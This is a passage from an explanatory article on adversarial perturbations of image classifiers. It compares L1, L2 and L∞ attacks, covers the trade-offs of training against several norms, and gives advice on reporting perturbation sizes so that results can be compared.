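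The amount by which the budget exceeds the smallest successful perturbation may also matter here. At an L1 budget of 4, attacks on the first two networks in the table succeeded on only about 8% to 13% of the images, so many of the successful perturbations were probably close to the smallest that would work.

Shirian and colleagues also compared the ImageNet perturbations with LPIPS and DISTS, two measures of image difference that use the internal features of neural networks. With a cap of 4/255, the median LPIPS distance of APGD-L1's images fell by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. With a cap of 8/255, the two medians fell by 38% and 33% for FMN, and by 26% and 18% for SLIDE. The distances also fell when the comparison included only images on which both versions of the attack had succeeded. Shirian and colleagues don't claim that people would find the capped changes harder to see.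 In the panda, macaw and cat experiment, distances of this general kind predicted human judgements worse than a simple 3-norm did, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing that conclusion.

### Does robustness carry over to another norm?

In a small experiment with digits, Chen and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples from either the L1 or the L2 attack helped against both. They attacked 1,000 training images, added the 9,000 resulting adversarial images to the training set, and retrained the network. Training on either L1 or L2 examples raised the average size of the L2 attack's perturbations by 25%. The L1 attack's perturbations grew by 21% after training on L1 examples but by only 10% after training on L2 examples. Every attack still succeeded, and the measured sizes are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation.

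Results are less reassuring for a network trained more strongly against a single norm. A group led by Aleksander Madry trained a well-known digit-recognition network against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 and invited others to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the limit in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*. They made adversarial images using three ordinary networks and tested the images on the defended one. The table gives their untargeted results, where κ is the confidence setting that makes an attack go beyond the decision boundary.

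| Attack | κ | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD | 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Carlini and Wagner (L2) | 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Carlini and Wagner (L2) | 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| Projected gradient descent (L∞) | – | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

Two of these attacks have an L∞ size of 0.80, yet their L1 sizes differ by a factor of 14. The difference is visible in Sharma and Chen's pictures, where the L∞ attack's digits have obvious noise all over them and the EAD digits are much cleaner. They conclude that L∞ alone is a poor measure of visual distortion.

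The experiment is weaker evidence about robustness. All the perturbations in the table exceed the L∞ limit of 0.3, so none disproves the defence's original claim. They are also large. The closest 7 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison of digits differ by 19.9 in L1 and 3.21 in L2, and EAD needed larger perturbations in both norms to reach 94.5%, so a perturbation of this size could in principle turn one digit into another. Croce and colleagues' region search provides firmer evidence. At an L2 limit of 2, it reduced the accuracy of a digit network from a public challenge, also trained against L∞ attacks, to 3.2%.

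Training with a larger L∞ limit didn't solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen raised the limit from 0.3 to 0.4, the network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 98.16% to 11.35%, the same accuracy it would get by labeling every digit a 1.

### Why two norms can conflict

A linear classifier is most robust to L1 attacks when its weights are spread evenly across features, and most robust to L∞ attacks when they are concentrated on one feature, so it can't be optimal against both. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh prove a more general version of this trade-off that holds for any classifier on a simple kind of data.

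Each input in their model has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals the label with some fixed probability. It also has d noisy, weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η for one class and −η for the other. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label 97.7% of the time.

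A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands any L∞ perturbation below 1, but an L1 change of 2 reverses that feature. If the classifier adds up the weak features instead, it typically withstands an L1 change of 100 or more, but shifting every feature by 0.04, which is an L∞ change of only 0.04, makes one class look like the other.

No classifier can avoid this. Suppose the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input from class +1, while the L∞ attacker raises all the weak features of an input from class −1 by 0.04. Both inputs now have a strong feature that points to −1 with the same probability and weak features with a mean of +0.02. Because they follow the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart, and any prediction is wrong for one of them. The error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than always predicting the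 same class.

Tramèr and Boneh point out that real data are much more complicated and that the theorem doesn't prove the conflict is unavoidable in practice. The result also depends on the two budgets. For instance, an L1 attacker with a budget of 0.5 couldn't reverse the strong feature.

Against a linear classifier, an attack that mixes norms, say by using half of an L1 budget and half of an L∞ budget on the same image, does no better than the stronger of the two attacks alone. The mixed attack lowers the margin by the average of what the two full attacks would achieve, which is never more than the larger of the two. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks for CIFAR-10 behaved the same way, but that mixing L∞ noise with a small rotation was stronger than either alone.

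### Training against several norms

Union accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under every attack in a set, typically one each for L1, L2 and L∞. As *S2O* (2026) notes, it can't exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies. If a classifier gets 60% of inputs right under an L1 attack and 60% under an L2 attack, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many inputs it gets wrong under both.

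Tramèr and Boneh's "max" method attacks each training image in every norm and trains the network on the result with the highest loss, while their "avg" method trains it on all the results. Networks trained against several attacks were usually 5 to 10 points less accurate than networks trained against one. On digits, the network trained against three norms was only about 50% accurate. Training had masked the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks use, so the network looked more robust than it was until it was tested with attacks that don't use gradients.

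Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that three separate attacks waste information because each ignores the regions that the other norms allow. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) is a single attack. At each step, it computes the best L1, L2 and L∞ moves from the current point, projects each onto its own norm ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss.

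MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for the earlier methods, with perturbation limits of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. On digits, it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1%. These figures predate the stronger L1 attacks of 2021 and may be too high.

Progress since then has been gradual. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks and weights them differently for each input. Its union accuracy is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD. Its accuracy on unperturbed images from the second dataset is 73.58%, so nearly half of the images it normally classifies correctly are vulnerable in at least one norm.

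Union accuracies are comparable only when their perturbation limits match. *S2O* tests CIFAR-10 networks with two sets of limits. Both use 12 for L1, but one uses 2/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, and the other uses 8/255 and 1.5. A figure reported only as "union accuracy on CIFAR-10" could refer to either set.

The same problem affects the results of *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The models' accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average over several norms than under L∞ attacks, and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. The L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. But their accuracy under L1 attacks depends on the L1 limit, and a lower limit would have shrunk the gap.

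Scionis and colleagues rank 30 defences on their whole curves of accuracy against perturbation size, separately for each of four norms, so they don't have to choose a perturbation limit. One model trained against L∞ ranks first under L∞ but in the bottom half under the other three norms. Another, trained against L1, L2 and L∞, ranks near the top under L0 and L1 but 15th under L∞, so training against several norms doesn't guarantee a high rank under all of them. Robustness in one norm is therefore a poor predictor of robustness in another, although three models on ImageNet rank near the top under all four.

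### Reporting a size that others can compare

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the limit as part of what "robust" means, so a robustness figure without them is incomplete. A reported perturbation size needs somewhat more:

- the norm that the attack minimised, and the L1, L2 and L∞ sizes and effective support of the perturbations it returned
- the number of coordinates and the range of their values
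- whether the attack was targeted, and its confidence setting
- whether each size is the smallest the attack could find or only the size it reached within a fixed budget
- the number of inputs, how many the model already got wrong, and how many attacks failed

The range of values can be ambiguous because many networks first subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a change measured after this step is four times as large as the same change to the image. When the three colours have different standard deviations, no single factor converts the L1 or L2 size back to the image's scale. Shirian and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring everything on the 0-to-1 image and treating this step as part of the classifier.

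Failed attacks need the most care, because an average over successes alone can mislead, as it did in the comparison of attack losses. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a one-step L1 attack succeeded on only one of 100 images, so its average L2 size of 0.187 describes a single perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on all 100 images, with an average of 0.705, so the two averages are not comparable.

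A median handles failed attacks better than an average does, because a tester can count each failure as larger than any size found. Suppose four attacks find sizes of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and a fifth fails. The average of the four successes is 0.35, which leaves out the failure, while the median of all five is 0.4. The median is also less sensitive to a few extreme images. If the fifth attack had found a perturbation of size 6, the average would be 1.48 and the median would still be 0.4. Shirian and colleagues use medians because their perturbation sizes and effective supports are strongly skewed. When more than half of the attacks fail, the median is unknown, and the report should give the success rate at a stated limit instead.

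A tester comparing two attacks should use the same images for both. Otherwise, an attack tested on easier images will seem to find smaller perturbations.

When perturbations are measured in different norms, comparing ratios is safer than comparing raw sizes. In Chen and colleagues' retraining experiment, an L2 perturbation size rose from 1.97 to 2.47 and an L1 size from 14.1 to 17.0. The relative increases of 25% and 21% can be compared because, unlike the raw increases of 0.5 and 2.9, they don't depend on the units or the number of pixels. Both percentages are calculated from upper bounds on the smallest perturbation, so a stronger attack could change either one.
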